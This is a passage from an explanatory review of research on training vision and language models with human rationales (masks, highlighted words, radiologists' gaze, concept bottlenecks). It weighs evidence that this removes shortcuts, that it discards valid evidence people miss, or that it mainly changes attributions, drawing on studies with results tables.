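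The best-aligned network, DenseNet121, reached 38% of human agreement, a raw correlation of about 0.25. Only 42 of the 84 networks beat a single map made by averaging people's choices over many pictures, which mostly picks out the middle of the frame. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment tended to fall as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8%, reached only 22% of human agreement, the same as a network with 63% accuracy.

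The pattern held on two other measures. One used maps from a game between two people. In the other, 199 people saw partly hidden pictures for 400 milliseconds and had to decide almost at once whether each contained an animal. The researchers compared how quickly people and networks became accurate as more of the picture became visible.

The 84 networks also differ in design, size and training data, and any of these could make a network both more accurate and less likely to rely on the parts of an image that people use. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether training a given network to match people would make it less accurate. Testing that requires changing the training while keeping the network the same.

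Fel and colleagues used the neural harmonizer to train four networks. A vision transformer (ViT) went from 28.7% to 72.6% of human agreement, and its accuracy improved by 4%. Two older networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, made similar gains. The fourth, EfficientNetB0, became much more aligned but hardly more accurate. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, describes the rise in accuracy as a surprise. The original aim was to make models easier to understand. Attribution maps had been of little use to people in complex cases, possibly because the models didn't reason as people do.

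The training seems to have changed more than the maps it targeted. The harmonized ViT also behaved more like people in the animal test, which was not part of the loss. But its attention weights came no closer to the human maps (the correlation was 0.39 without the harmonizer and 0.38 with it). Fel and colleagues infer that the method affects how the network combines information rather than how it allocates attention.

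So alignment doesn't have to reduce accuracy. It is less clear whether the harmonizer removed shortcuts, because the test photographs also came from ImageNet. A shortcut that works on ImageNet's training pictures should also work on its test pictures, so a network that stopped using it should lose accuracy there, as the human-cue model does in the three-cue example. The networks gained accuracy instead, which suggests that the maps taught them something useful that the labels alone had not. Some of the gain may come from the training settings. The researchers confirmed that ordinary training with the same settings gave VGG16 and ResNet50 their published accuracy, but they report no such check for the ViT, which benefited most.

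The researchers suggest that recent unaligned networks may have come to rely on different evidence than people do because the networks had become better than people at the task. They consider it equally likely that the networks were exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet. If the first explanation is right, some of the evidence people ignore is valid.

### Is it the mask or the penalty?

A mask shows where the object is, and a network can learn from that without any penalty on its attributions. To test how much this matters, Chen and colleagues in 2026 compared their selective penalty with two controls that used the same human masks. One control blanked out the background in some training pictures, and the other pasted each object onto a background from a different picture. They used two collections of photographs, Saliency-Bench and ImageNet-S, and three networks, including CLIP, which had already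 learned from captioned pictures.

| Photographs and network | Ordinary training | Background blanked | Background swapped | Selective penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6% | 64.4% | 64.8% | 65.4% |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8% | 57.5% | 58.8% | 58.1% |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.2% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1% | 76.9% | 74.9% | 79.4% |
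| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.3% | 70.8% | 69.1% | 73.1% |
| Average | 64.2% | 67.6% | 67.3% | 68.6% |

The penalty has the best average, but it wins in only three of the six rows. Over half of its average gain over ordinary training comes from one row, ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench, where ordinary training did unusually badly. Blanking out backgrounds achieves more than three-quarters of the same average gain. So the masks clearly helped, and the penalty on attributions added a little more on average. The researchers didn't test meaningless masks, a control that has undercut some similar results in visual question answering.

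The penalty did have one advantage over the controls. It didn't lower the ViT's accuracy on ImageNet-S, whereas both kinds of background editing did. Two older penalties, which treat everything outside the mask alike, did even worse than the editing. They cut accuracy from 79.1% to 70.1% and 70.8%, even though the network's most important region fell on the marked object more often than before. The ViT may have lost valid context or background shortcuts that still worked on the test pictures, or the penalties may have interfered with training. Accuracy on familiar pictures isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

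Poor masks can also lower accuracy. When Hong and colleagues trained with masks from a general-purpose segmentation program, which often missed the relevant object, accuracy fell on all four of their datasets of everyday photographs, by up to 2.65 points.

Chen and colleagues also tried their penalty on an AI agent that operates a phone by looking at the screen, using boxes around the correct buttons as masks. The share of successful clicks rose from 84.6% with ordinary training to 89.2% with the penalty. Using the boxes only to hide or blur the rest of the screen gave 86.2%, and rewarding the agent for successful clicks gave 87.7%. Each figure comes from one training run. The percentages are consistent with a test of just 65 clicks, in which case the penalty would have produced three more successful clicks than ordinary training.

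The researchers don't claim that their method protects against distribution shift. In a single run with noise added to the pictures, the penalised CLIP was still more accurate than the ordinary one, but its accuracy fell by 3.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the ordinary one. They also warn that human masks may leave out legitimate context, and that "erroneous prior constraints may suppress valid evidence". For instance, a mask drawn around a car excludes the road, which is reasonable evidence that the blurred shape on it is a car.

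### Reviews from elsewhere

The best evidence from natural data comes from text, because researchers have tested text models on material from new sources. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using words that people had highlighted. They then tested it on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and a separate set of much longer film reviews. They tried three ways of computing attributions and six ways of measuring how far the attributions were from the highlights.

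Many of the 18 combinations did significantly better than ordinary training on unfamiliar reviews, but none did on familiar ones. One of the most reliable multiplied each word's gradient by its input value and penalised the average absolute difference between the result and the highlights. With this combination, accuracy stayed at about 94% on familiar reviews, but rose from 90.7% to 92.0% on product reviews, from 92.1% to 94.6% on restaurant reviews and from 89.8% to 95.5% on long film reviews.

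The shortcut view predicts this. If ordinary training picks up words that merely happen to accompany praise in one set of film reviews, dropping them should bring no benefit on reviews from that set and a clear benefit elsewhere. A test on film reviews that other researchers had rewritten just enough to reverse their meaning also supports this view. The same penalty raised the share of reviews for which the model judged both the original and the edited version correctly from 73.9% to 81.5%. The method also helped with deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where the best combination raised the score on an unfamiliar dataset from 46.2 to 55.3 out of 100.

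Results depended heavily on the attribution method. One of the three methods used a separately trained component to produce the attributions, and with one distance measure it lowered accuracy on long film reviews to 74.7%. Joshi and colleagues suspect this happened because they hadn't trained the component to reflect what the model used. A model can satisfy a penalty on such attributions without changing its reasons as intended.

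Since highlighting words takes time, they also tested using fewer rationales. They supplied rationales for 5% of the training set, choosing reviews in which no word had stood out to an ordinarily trained model. Accuracy on long film reviews was 96.5%, compared with 92.4% when the 5% was chosen at random and 95.5% when every review had a rationale. Oddly, accuracy fell when they used the same method to choose more reviews, to 95.3% with 15% of the training set and 93.5% with half.

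These figures are averages of three training runs, and the ordinary model's accuracy on this set varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so the exact order may be due to chance. On artificial sentences that test particular skills, such as coping with negation or typing errors, only the full set of rationales improved on ordinary training.

The penalty can also use a general list of positive and negative words instead of highlights in individual reviews. With that list, it reached 95.8% on long film reviews but did less well on the artificial sentences. When annotators did work on individual reviews, an hour spent on rationales improved performance on unfamiliar data more than an hour spent labelling new examples.

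This is good evidence that human reasons can remove shortcuts, but people are unlikely to miss much when they judge sentiment. A review counts as positive because a reader would take it that way, so the words readers cite cover most of the valid evidence. People are also unlikely to miss much in most photographs of dogs. Diagnosis is different because a biopsy or the later course of an illness can show that every doctor who looked at the scan was wrong.

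### Where doctors look

Doctors can supply rationales for medical images with almost no effort, because an eye tracker can record where they look while they read a scan. The recording is turned into a heat map that is brightest where the doctor looked longest, which can guide training much as an outline would. Gaze data is a looser rationale, since doctors also look at things they wouldn't give as reasons for a diagnosis.

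Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking-Enhanced Deep Learning for Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 41 studies that combine gaze with image networks, many of which reported improvements. Researchers often enlarge a small dataset by adding altered copies of its images. One study of knee X-rays used predictions of where radiologists would look to keep the important areas intact in these copies, and accuracy in recognising osteoarthritis rose from 55.3% to 58.8%. Another study used predicted gaze to guide a network on mammograms and chest X-rays. The network relied less on shortcuts, and its accuracy and AUC improved. A third compared six attribution methods on chest X-rays and found that each matched radiologists' gaze better when the network was right than when it was wrong, though this may only be because some X-rays are easy for both radiologists and networks.

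Duan and colleagues couldn't estimate the overall size of the benefit because the studies they reviewed differed too much in their tasks, networks and measures to combine. Instead, they took one key result from each study, normally the main test result or the most clinically important one. Some studies found little improvement over a strong network trained without gaze. The reviewers call for experiments that change only the use of gaze, and for tests on images from other hospitals, where the removal of a shortcut ought to show.

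They also note that radiologists' gaze and the network's attributions often differ, and that the network may use "discriminative cues outside of overt radiologist fixations". Someone who trains the network to match the gaze treats every such difference as the network's mistake.

### Why planted shortcuts can't settle the question

Decoy MNIST and Iris-Cancer were well designed to show that a penalty can remove a known shortcut. They could hardly have shown that a penalty also removes valid evidence, because both used forbidding masks, which left the network free to use any valid evidence that people had overlooked. Digits probably contain little such evidence anyway, since people can see what distinguishes one digit from another.

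Tests on natural data could include such a loss, but their results show only the net effect. To measure the loss separately from the gain, researchers would need to know of a valid feature that people don't perceive, and it is hard to deliberately test for a feature that nobody has noticed.

An experimenter could build an artificial test by keeping the grey squares and adding a faint texture to the whole image that people would overlook but that still matches the digit at test time. One network would train with a mask that permits only the strokes of the digit, and another with a mask that forbids only the square. Any gap between their test scores would be the accuracy lost by banning what people didn't mention. But the experimenter would have chosen the strength of the texture, so the gap wouldn't show how much accuracy is lost on real scans or documents. Measuring that loss requires a task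 in which the right answer doesn't depend on human judgement and people's marks may leave out real evidence. Chest X-rays with outlines drawn by experts come closer to that than digits or film reviews do.

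## The case that human reasons also remove valid evidence

As Hong and colleagues proved, hiding relevant evidence can't improve the best possible model while conditions stay the same. An ideal predictor can simply ignore whatever doesn't help. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the amount at stake as

*I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*)

*Y* is the right answer, *X* is the whole input and *C* is whatever people have named in it. The expression is the average number of bits by which the whole input reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows *C*. It is zero only if the rest of the input adds no information about the answer.

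Suppose 100 X-rays show a shadow that radiologists cite as a sign of pneumonia, and 70 of the patients have it. Someone who knows only about the shadow does best by answering "pneumonia" every time, and is right 70 times. Suppose 60 of the X-rays also have a faint texture that nobody notices, and that 54 of those 60 patients have pneumonia, while only 16 of the other 40 do. A model that uses the texture answers "pneumonia" for the 60 and "healthy" for the 40, and is right 54 + 24 = 78 times. The texture adds an average of 0.21 bits of information per patient about whether they have pneumonia.

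Losing information doesn't always lower accuracy. If 48 of the 60 had pneumonia and 22 of the other 40, "pneumonia" would be the best answer for both groups, and accuracy would be 70% with or without the texture. The texture would still provide 0.05 bits of information, because a model could use it to put the risk at 80% for the first group and 55% for the second. A doctor could use that difference to decide whom to treat first, but measuring accuracy alone wouldn't reveal its loss.

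The formula also doesn't distinguish valid features from shortcuts. If one hospital sees most of the pneumonia cases and stamps its name on its X-rays, the stamp carries information about pneumonia too, but it stops being useful when the model is used at another hospital.

### When a restriction helps anyway

Real models have to learn from limited data how much weight each feature deserves, and small errors add up. Take the earlier example without its shortcut, so that there is one cue people cite and one they don't, each of strength 1. Then add 1,000 irrelevant features, and suppose that training sets each weight to the average of the feature times the label over *n* examples. The two real cues get weights close to 1. An irrelevant feature ought to get 0, but chance typically moves its weight by about 1/√*n*. The score then has a mean of about 2 and a variance of about 2 + 1000/*n*, so accuracy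 is roughly

Φ(2/√(2 + 1000/*n*))

With 100 examples, the unrestricted model scores 71.8%, well below the 84.1% of a model that uses only the human cue. The two are level at 500 examples. With 10,000, the unrestricted model reaches 91.6%, close to the 92.1% possible with perfect weights.

A mask that removes valid evidence can therefore still raise accuracy when data are scarce, but lower it once data are plentiful. Medical datasets are often small, so a mask that helps in a pilot study may reduce accuracy as the hospital collects more scans.

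### Chest X-rays with and without a shortcut

Viviano and colleagues ran the same methods on data with a shortcut and on data without one, which comes close to measuring the gain and the loss separately. They first used artificial pictures of one or two crosses, in which the position of a small box revealed the answer. At test time the boxes swapped corners, and an ordinary network's AUC fell to 0, meaning it ranked everything backwards. Masked training (which uses only images with shuffled backgrounds), ActDiff and the adversarial version of ActDiff all solved the task. The two gradient penalties, GradMask and the one from Ross and colleagues, kept the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best performance.

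The first medical task was to recognise an enlarged heart, using X-rays from two collections, PadChest and one from the US National Institutes of Health. In one version of the data, 90% of the training patients with enlarged hearts came from one collection and 90% of those without came from the other. The test data reversed this. In the other version, each collection supplied half of each group. Earlier networks had relied on patients' shoulders, which look different at different sites, so the researchers used a circular mask that cut off the edges of the image. The mask was the same for every patient, so it's a much cruder rationale than an expert's outline.

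The second task was to recognise pneumonia, with masks that were boxes around the signs of disease. The shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam, front to back or back to front, which again predicted the diagnosis in training but had the reverse correlation in testing. The heart task had 5,542 training images and the pneumonia task had 2,696. The researchers trained ten networks with each method and tested them all on intact images. The table gives the average AUC.

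| Training | Heart, shortcut reverses | Heart, no shortcut | Pneumonia, shortcut reverses | Pneumonia, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Ross penalty | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

Most methods helped when there was a shortcut to remove, although the Ross penalty made the heart task worse. Without a shortcut, the best result was a gain of 0.01, and some of the losses were severe. Masked training for pneumonia lost 0.26 with the small boxes, which made it no better than guessing, but only 0.03 with the circle, which left most of the chest visible. These results are roughly consistent with the information argument.

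The researchers had tuned each method on validation data in which the shortcut had already reversed. In a further experiment, they gave the validation data the same skew as the training data, as would happen if a hospital used only its own records. Masked training then lowered the validation AUC, the only score such a hospital would see, from 0.96 to 0.93 for hearts and from 0.92 to 0.57 for pneumonia. It raised the test AUC from 0.64 to 0.78 for hearts and from 0.37 to 0.43 for pneumonia.

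### What lowered the scores?

The losses may have a cause other than discarded evidence. Training may have gone wrong, or the networks may have struggled with intact images after training on shuffled ones.

ActDiff's result on hearts looks like a training failure. Its AUC of 0.63 has a standard deviation of 0.20 across the ten networks, compared with 0.01 for ordinary training, which suggests that some networks learned the task and others hardly learned it. The researchers suspected that their search had not allowed a weak enough penalty. When they lowered the minimum weight from 0.0001 to 10⁻¹⁶, the search selected the new minimum and the AUC returned to 0.93. But a weight that small effectively switches the penalty off, so this doesn't show that ActDiff can work without lowering the AUC.

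On pneumonia, the wider search chose a weight of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, yet the AUC rose only from 0.60 to 0.61. At this weight the penalty would have to reach about 590 trillion to add 1 to the loss, which makes it hard to believe Viviano and colleagues' suspicion that the small boxes make even a tiny penalty powerful. If the AUC stays low when the penalty is practically absent, the penalty can't be what is discarding the evidence. With the shortcut present, the same search gave ActDiff an AUC of 0.71, against 0.20 for ordinary training, but the weight was below 10⁻¹², so something other than the penalty must account for most of that gain. One candidate is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, since the search had chosen rates about 55 and 590 times smaller than those of the ordinary networks.

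The gradient penalties kept an AUC of 0.75 on pneumonia, but this may be because they had little effect, so it isn't good evidence that they spare valid features. The search chose the weakest penalty allowed for GradMask, and neither method brought the network's attributions any closer to the boxes. The Ross penalty's AUC fell to 0.57 on hearts, also at the weakest weight allowed, so that drop is equally hard to attribute to the loss of valid evidence.

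Masked training has no penalty to tune, but its networks had never seen an intact background before the test. That mismatch is a likelier explanation for an AUC of 0.50 than a lack of usable evidence inside the boxes, since people drew them around signs of pneumonia. The small drop from 0.93 to 0.90 on hearts is the best candidate for a real loss of evidence, because the circle changed less of the image and the results varied little between networks. Even there, the mismatch could explain some or all of the drop.

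### Are the marked words enough?

One way to deal with the mismatch is to train a model on both whole and masked inputs, then test it on each. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) did this with text in *What to Learn, and How*. To test whether a human rationale contains enough to predict the label, they deleted everything else and measured how often a model still answered correctly. They call this rate sufficiency-accuracy. They used the language model BERT and three datasets in which people had marked the relevant text. The first column of figures gives average lengths in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

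| Dataset and task | Marked / total length | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, marked text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC: is this answer to a question about a passage true? | 52 / 336 | 68.1% | 73.9% |
| FEVER: does this article support a claim? | 47 / 356 | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| E-SNLI: does one sentence support or contradict another? | 6 / 24 | 89.7% | 73.9% |

These figures come from a model trained only on full texts. On MultiRC the rest of the passage was mostly a distraction, and on FEVER it made little difference. On E-SNLI, deleting the unmarked words lowered the model's score by almost 16 points.

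Some of that loss was again due to unfamiliar input. When Carton and colleagues replaced the unmarked words with a placeholder instead of deleting them, accuracy fell on all three datasets, although the model had the same information. After they trained the model on both full and reduced texts, the two ways of hiding words gave similar results, and accuracy on E-SNLI's marked words became almost perfect. But the pattern of marks probably gave away the answer, because the annotators had followed different marking rules for different labels.

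The pneumonia boxes could have caused a similar problem, since a healthy lung has nothing to put a box around. Unless the healthy X-rays had stand-in boxes, the pattern of shuffling would have revealed the diagnosis during masked training. A network that learned to use that pattern would fail on intact images.

MultiRC's net gain of 6 points also includes losses. The model failed on 26% of the questions when it saw only the marked text, and it would have answered 27% of those correctly with the full text. Using only the rationales therefore lost about 7 right answers in every 100 questions and added about 13. Some of the 7 may have been lucky guesses, since each answer is either true or false. In one case, a passage says that Mandy's favourite class is art and that she likes making pictures of flowers. The question is what Mandy likes to do, and the proposed answer is "making pictures of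 baseball". The annotator hadn't marked the words about flowers, and without them two of the researchers' models accepted the wrong answer.

Any reader of that passage can see the flowers, so rationales can omit valid evidence that people notice. Annotators mark enough to satisfy themselves, and another person can fill in the rest from context. Carton and colleagues found that such omissions do more harm than irrelevant additions. On MultiRC, randomly deleting about 40% of the marked text eliminated its advantage, while adding the same amount of irrelevant text did much less damage.

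This affected training as well. In a common design, one network learns to select the words that people marked, and a second network answers using only those words. This design scored 67.0% on MultiRC and 87.8% on E-SNLI, worse than ordinary training, and 90.7% on FEVER, slightly better. The researchers then tried dozens of variants. The best variant for each dataset scored 71.2% on MultiRC, 90.1% on E-SNLI and 91.5% on FEVER. All three let the second network read the whole text, with tags showing which words the first had selected, so the human rationales guided the second network without hiding any text from it.

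### Predicting only from named concepts

A mask lets a model use anything within the permitted region, whereas a concept bottleneck limits the model to concepts that people have named. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), one network predicts these concepts from an image, such as the colour of a bird's wing or the shape of its beak. A second network predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Training uses labels for both the concepts and the answers, with a loss for each. A user can correct a concept that the first network got wrong and see how the answer changes.

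The method was competitive with ordinary networks at grading arthritis in knee X-rays and at distinguishing 200 bird species using 112 concepts. That could mean the concepts covered nearly all the useful evidence. Researchers test what a list of concepts leaves out by adding a side channel, which carries unnamed features directly from the image to the final step, and measuring how much accuracy it recovers.

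Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did this with the bird photographs and with photographs of 50 kinds of animal in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). For each dataset, they used a long list of concepts, then the same list with most of the concepts deleted. Their strict bottleneck rounds every predicted concept to yes or no.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
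|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Strict bottleneck | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Bottleneck with side channel | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Correct concepts, without the image | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

With the long concept lists, the bottleneck barely lowers accuracy, and on birds it raises it slightly, as a restriction can when data are limited. With nine animal concepts, it lowers accuracy by 24 points, and the side channel recovers nearly all of that loss. Every photograph of the same kind of animal has the same concept labels, so no model can separate two kinds that share all nine from the labels alone. Even with every concept correct, accuracy is 76.2% (last row), about 16 points below a network that can use the whole image.

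For the birds, by contrast, correct values for the 22 concepts would be enough for 84.9% accuracy, well above what the unrestricted network achieves from the photographs. The strict bottleneck scores only 47.9% because its first network makes mistakes, the short list has little redundancy to compensate for them, and rounding discards the network's confidence levels. So the 20 points that the side channel recovers needn't come from evidence missing from the list.

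Espinosa Zarlenga found an even larger gap with 22 bird concepts. A bottleneck scored 47.6%, and a model with 500 additional unnamed features scored 73.3%.

In all these experiments, the researchers deleted concepts that people had already named. The results show how much a known omission can reduce performance, but not how much people fail to notice in real scans or documents. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete concept lists are normal in practice because good concepts are expensive to label and hard to anticipate. Espinosa Zarlenga's evidence is that models that get their concepts from automatic pipelines still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks.

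A very long list of concepts may be incomplete too. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a language model whose predictions pass through 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unnamed ones that it learns during training. A residual channel carries whatever the two sets fail to reproduce. When the researchers trained a smaller version without the residual, its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a passage, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. Guessing gives 0.25, so the residual accounted for nearly half of the model's improvement over guessing. Some of what the residual carried may have made up for imprecision in the two sets rather than for missing concepts. With the residual in place, adding concepts made the model slightly worse, but the difference didn't grow as the researchers trained with more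 computing power.

### Why side channels can exaggerate the loss

Models use side channels even when the concepts contain everything the task requires. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measured this by replacing the side channel's output with a value that doesn't depend on the input and counting how often the prediction stayed the same. One task was to add two handwritten digits, with the digits themselves as the concepts. Models trained only for accuracy still relied heavily on the side channel. When the researchers penalised this reliance, models with a flexible final step became almost independent of the side channel and were still highly accurate.

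Models with a simple final step did need the side channel to recover accuracy, but it helped by combining the named concepts, not by adding evidence. Suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is true. A weighted sum of the two concepts can't express that rule, but a weighted sum of "first but not second" and "second but not first" can, and the side channel can supply those combinations.

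On photographs of celebrities, where the concepts weren't sufficient, Debot and Marra compared models trained with and without the penalty to predict whether a person was young. The best model without it scored 84.94% and gave much of its weight to unnamed features, while the best model with it scored 84.75% and relied mainly on concepts such as grey hair. So a model's heavy use of unnamed features is a poor guide to how much accuracy would fall without them.

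*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead discourages unnecessary use of the side channel by randomly switching it off during training. The model then has to predict what it can from the concepts, and the side channel mainly helps with classes that the concepts can't predict.

### How leakage hides the loss

Strict bottlenecks may still let through information beyond the concepts they name. Suppose a network predicts whether a bird has black wings, and gives 0.9 for every crow and 0.8 for every raven. Both values mean yes, but the second network can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model that predicts whether a person is male encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for "young".

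Leakage makes a bottleneck more accurate than its named concepts would allow. If researchers compare a leaky bottleneck with an unrestricted network, they will therefore underestimate the evidence that the concepts leave out. In Espinosa Zarlenga's bird-classification experiments, bottlenecks trained to limit leakage lost more accuracy from a short list of concepts than those that leaked freely. So good performance from a bottleneck doesn't always show that people have named enough concepts.

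*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels between training images and retraining. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or the answer, so a bottleneck that still predicts well must be getting its information another way. One widely used type of model, which doesn't use human concept labels, leaked strongly, while the paper's new model showed no sign of leakage.

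Other tests compare how much a predicted concept reveals about the answer with how much the true concept does. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that these estimates depend partly on the classifier used to make them. A low leakage score can also be misleading. Of the four designs in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the one with almost no leakage predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its predictions don't depend on extra information in the concepts.

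Most researchers try to eliminate leakage, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues for keeping some of it when the concepts are incomplete. The proposed method adds a training penalty for wrong answers when all the named concepts have their correct values, which encourages the model to respond to people's corrections. Marcou and colleagues found that without such training, the accuracy of a model with a large side channel hardly changed when people corrected its concepts. With such training, the 73.3% bird model used the named concepts much as a strict bottleneck does. For each species, the bird model and a strict bottleneck shared an average of 4.31 of their five most heavily weighted features, compared with 4.45 for two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starts.

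The model therefore kept most of the human reasons and gained 26 points from something else. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can also let the model use shortcuts, and the score doesn't rule them out because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones. The extra evidence might be a detail of the plumage missing from the list, or a shortcut such as the water behind a duck.

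## The case that the explanation changes more than the model

Rationale supervision may not change the evidence a model uses, though both previous arguments assume it does. An explanation penalty acts on a model's attributions, and a model can sometimes change these while computing its answers much as before. Its accuracy may still rise, because almost any extra term in the loss makes the training data harder to fit closely. This effect, called regularisation, can help on new data whatever the extra term contains.

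If this usually happens, rationale supervision leaves the model relying on both shortcuts and the valid features that people miss, while making its attributions misleading about what it relies on.

### How an attribution can change by itself

Attention weights give the simplest example. Suppose a review consists of two words, "surprisingly watchable", and people highlighted only "watchable". Each layer of a transformer replaces the numbers at each word's position with a mixture of the numbers from all the positions. If a lower layer mixes the two words equally, each position then holds an equal mixture of both. A top layer that gives each position a weight of 0.5 produces the same mixture.

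Now suppose a penalty trains the top layer to put all its weight on "watchable". That position also holds half of each word, so the result is the same. Judging by the top layer's attention, the whole answer comes from "watchable", but half of it still comes from "surprisingly". Attention rollout, which multiplies the weights through all the layers, would give the correct split of 0.5 each.

Input gradients can also fail because they measure only the effect of a tiny change. In Decoy MNIST, the ten training shades are 25 steps apart. A network's output could stay constant around each of those shades and change steeply between them. Its gradient for the square would then be zero on every training image, even though the shade determined the answer. The networks that Ross and colleagues trained evidently didn't behave this way, since the penalty restored their accuracy when the shades became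 random. We would need experiments to learn how often training finds such a solution.

### Random cues

Wu and Mooney's method and HINT both improved accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CP v2, a set of questions about pictures. Its common answers differ between training and testing. Among yes/no questions, for example, "no" is more common in training and "yes" is more common in testing.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the human data were responsible by giving both methods bad cues. They took a model that had already learned the task and trained it further with human importance scores, with those scores reversed, or with random numbers. They also tried a penalty that uses no cues and pushes the score of every possible answer, including the right one, towards zero. If this penalty has the same weight as the ordinary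 loss, the total loss is lowest when a correct answer scores 0.5 instead of 1.

The table gives average accuracy over five runs. The last column is for the original dataset, where the common answers are the same in training and testing.

| Further training | Shifted test | Yes/no questions | "Other" questions | No shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 41.1% | 47.2% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human cues | 48.2% | 65.2% | 47.5% | 61.3% |
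| HINT, irrelevant cues | 48.0% | 67.2% | 47.1% | 60.3% |
| HINT, random cues | 48.1% | 66.9% | 46.9% | 59.5% |
| Wu and Mooney, human cues | 49.1% | 70.3% | 48.0% | 61.3% |
| Wu and Mooney, irrelevant cues | 49.2% | 73.4% | 46.4% | 59.1% |
| Wu and Mooney, random cues | 49.1% | 74.7% | 45.1% | 61.4% |
| Push all answers towards zero | 48.9% | 69.8% | 47.8% | 62.6% |

Random cues worked as well as human ones, even when the researchers drew new random numbers on every pass through the data. The cue-free penalty did about as well, although they applied it to only 1% of the training questions. Nearly all the improvement came on yes/no questions, where a model scores higher just by answering "no" less often.

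Shrestha and colleagues also point out that accuracy on the training questions fell, from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and human cues. They argue that a model that had learned to look in the right places wouldn't get so much worse at those questions. This is much weaker evidence against the methods than the random cues are, because giving up a shortcut should lower training accuracy, as it does in the three-cue example even for the model that keeps all the valid evidence.

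Without the shift, the score fell from 64.4% to 61.3%, but random cues lowered it by at least as much. So the fall isn't a sign that people's cues left out valid evidence, the problem described in the previous section. A more likely cause is that the models relied less on which answers are common. Knowing the common answers is a shortcut on the shifted test, but it is useful when those answers stay the same.

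The human cues did have some effect. With HINT, they raised the rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and human importance scores from 0.01 to 0.10, while random cues raised it to 0.05. With Wu and Mooney's method, human cues beat random ones by 2.9 points on "other" questions, but a larger loss on yes/no questions hid this gain in the overall score. Even with HINT and human cues, only 30% of the model's correct answers depended most on one of the three most relevant regions.

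### When the cues are right

A later method, *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), did pass the random-cue test. It combines four extra losses. One trains the model to answer from the marked objects alone, and another trains it to be unsure when it sees only the unmarked ones. The third reduces attributions outside the marks, and the fourth matches the attributions to the marks.

The main test used CLEVR-XAI, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes. On questions with shifted answers, VisFIS raised accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8%, and random marks lowered it to 33.3%. Random marks are a harsh control because they train the model to give low-confidence answers even when the relevant objects are in view. A fairer comparison is a model trained on random subsets of the objects without marks, which scored 39.1%. VisFIS scored 4.7 points higher than this model, and that difference seems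 to depend on the marks being right.

HINT scored only 38.0% on the same test, and Wu and Mooney's method scored only 37.3%. This fits the earlier finding that their cues added little.

The marks in CLEVR-XAI come from the program that created the scenes, so they are exact and omit nothing relevant. People's marks are less reliable. On VQA-HAT, the source of HINT's human attention maps, VisFIS scored 31.2% on the shifted questions, compared with 29.3% for the best model without marks.

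Ying and colleagues also examined 4 million predictions to see when a human-like explanation goes with a right answer. They checked whether each explanation was faithful, meaning that keeping or removing the objects it ranked highest affected the model's confidence. Among the most faithful explanations, those that best matched the marks went with right answers about 90% of the time, and those that matched worst did so about 12.5% of the time. Among unfaithful explanations, the match had almost no relation to accuracy. So an explanation's agreement with people helps indicate whether an answer is right only if the explanation describes what the model does, and training on the explanation can make it less faithful.

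### Did the models have anything to look at?

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that earlier tests understated what these methods can do. The models receive only a list of objects from a separate detector, not the picture. If the detector mistakes a cow for a dog, training the model to rely on that object won't help it answer "cow". In GQA, a large collection of questions about photographs, only 30% of the training questions came with all the relevant visual information. The usual way of choosing the relevant objects made this worse, because it goes by position alone and more than half of the objects it picked were irrelevant.

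To correct this, the researchers added the missing objects to the training data and checked each marked object's identity as well as its location. They then tested the models on questions with shifted answers where the detector had found every relevant object.

| Method | Ordinary training inputs | Corrected training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| HINT | 54.8% | 64.2% |
| Wu and Mooney | 56.1% | 64.3% |
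| Matching attention to the marks | 55.3% | 66.2% |
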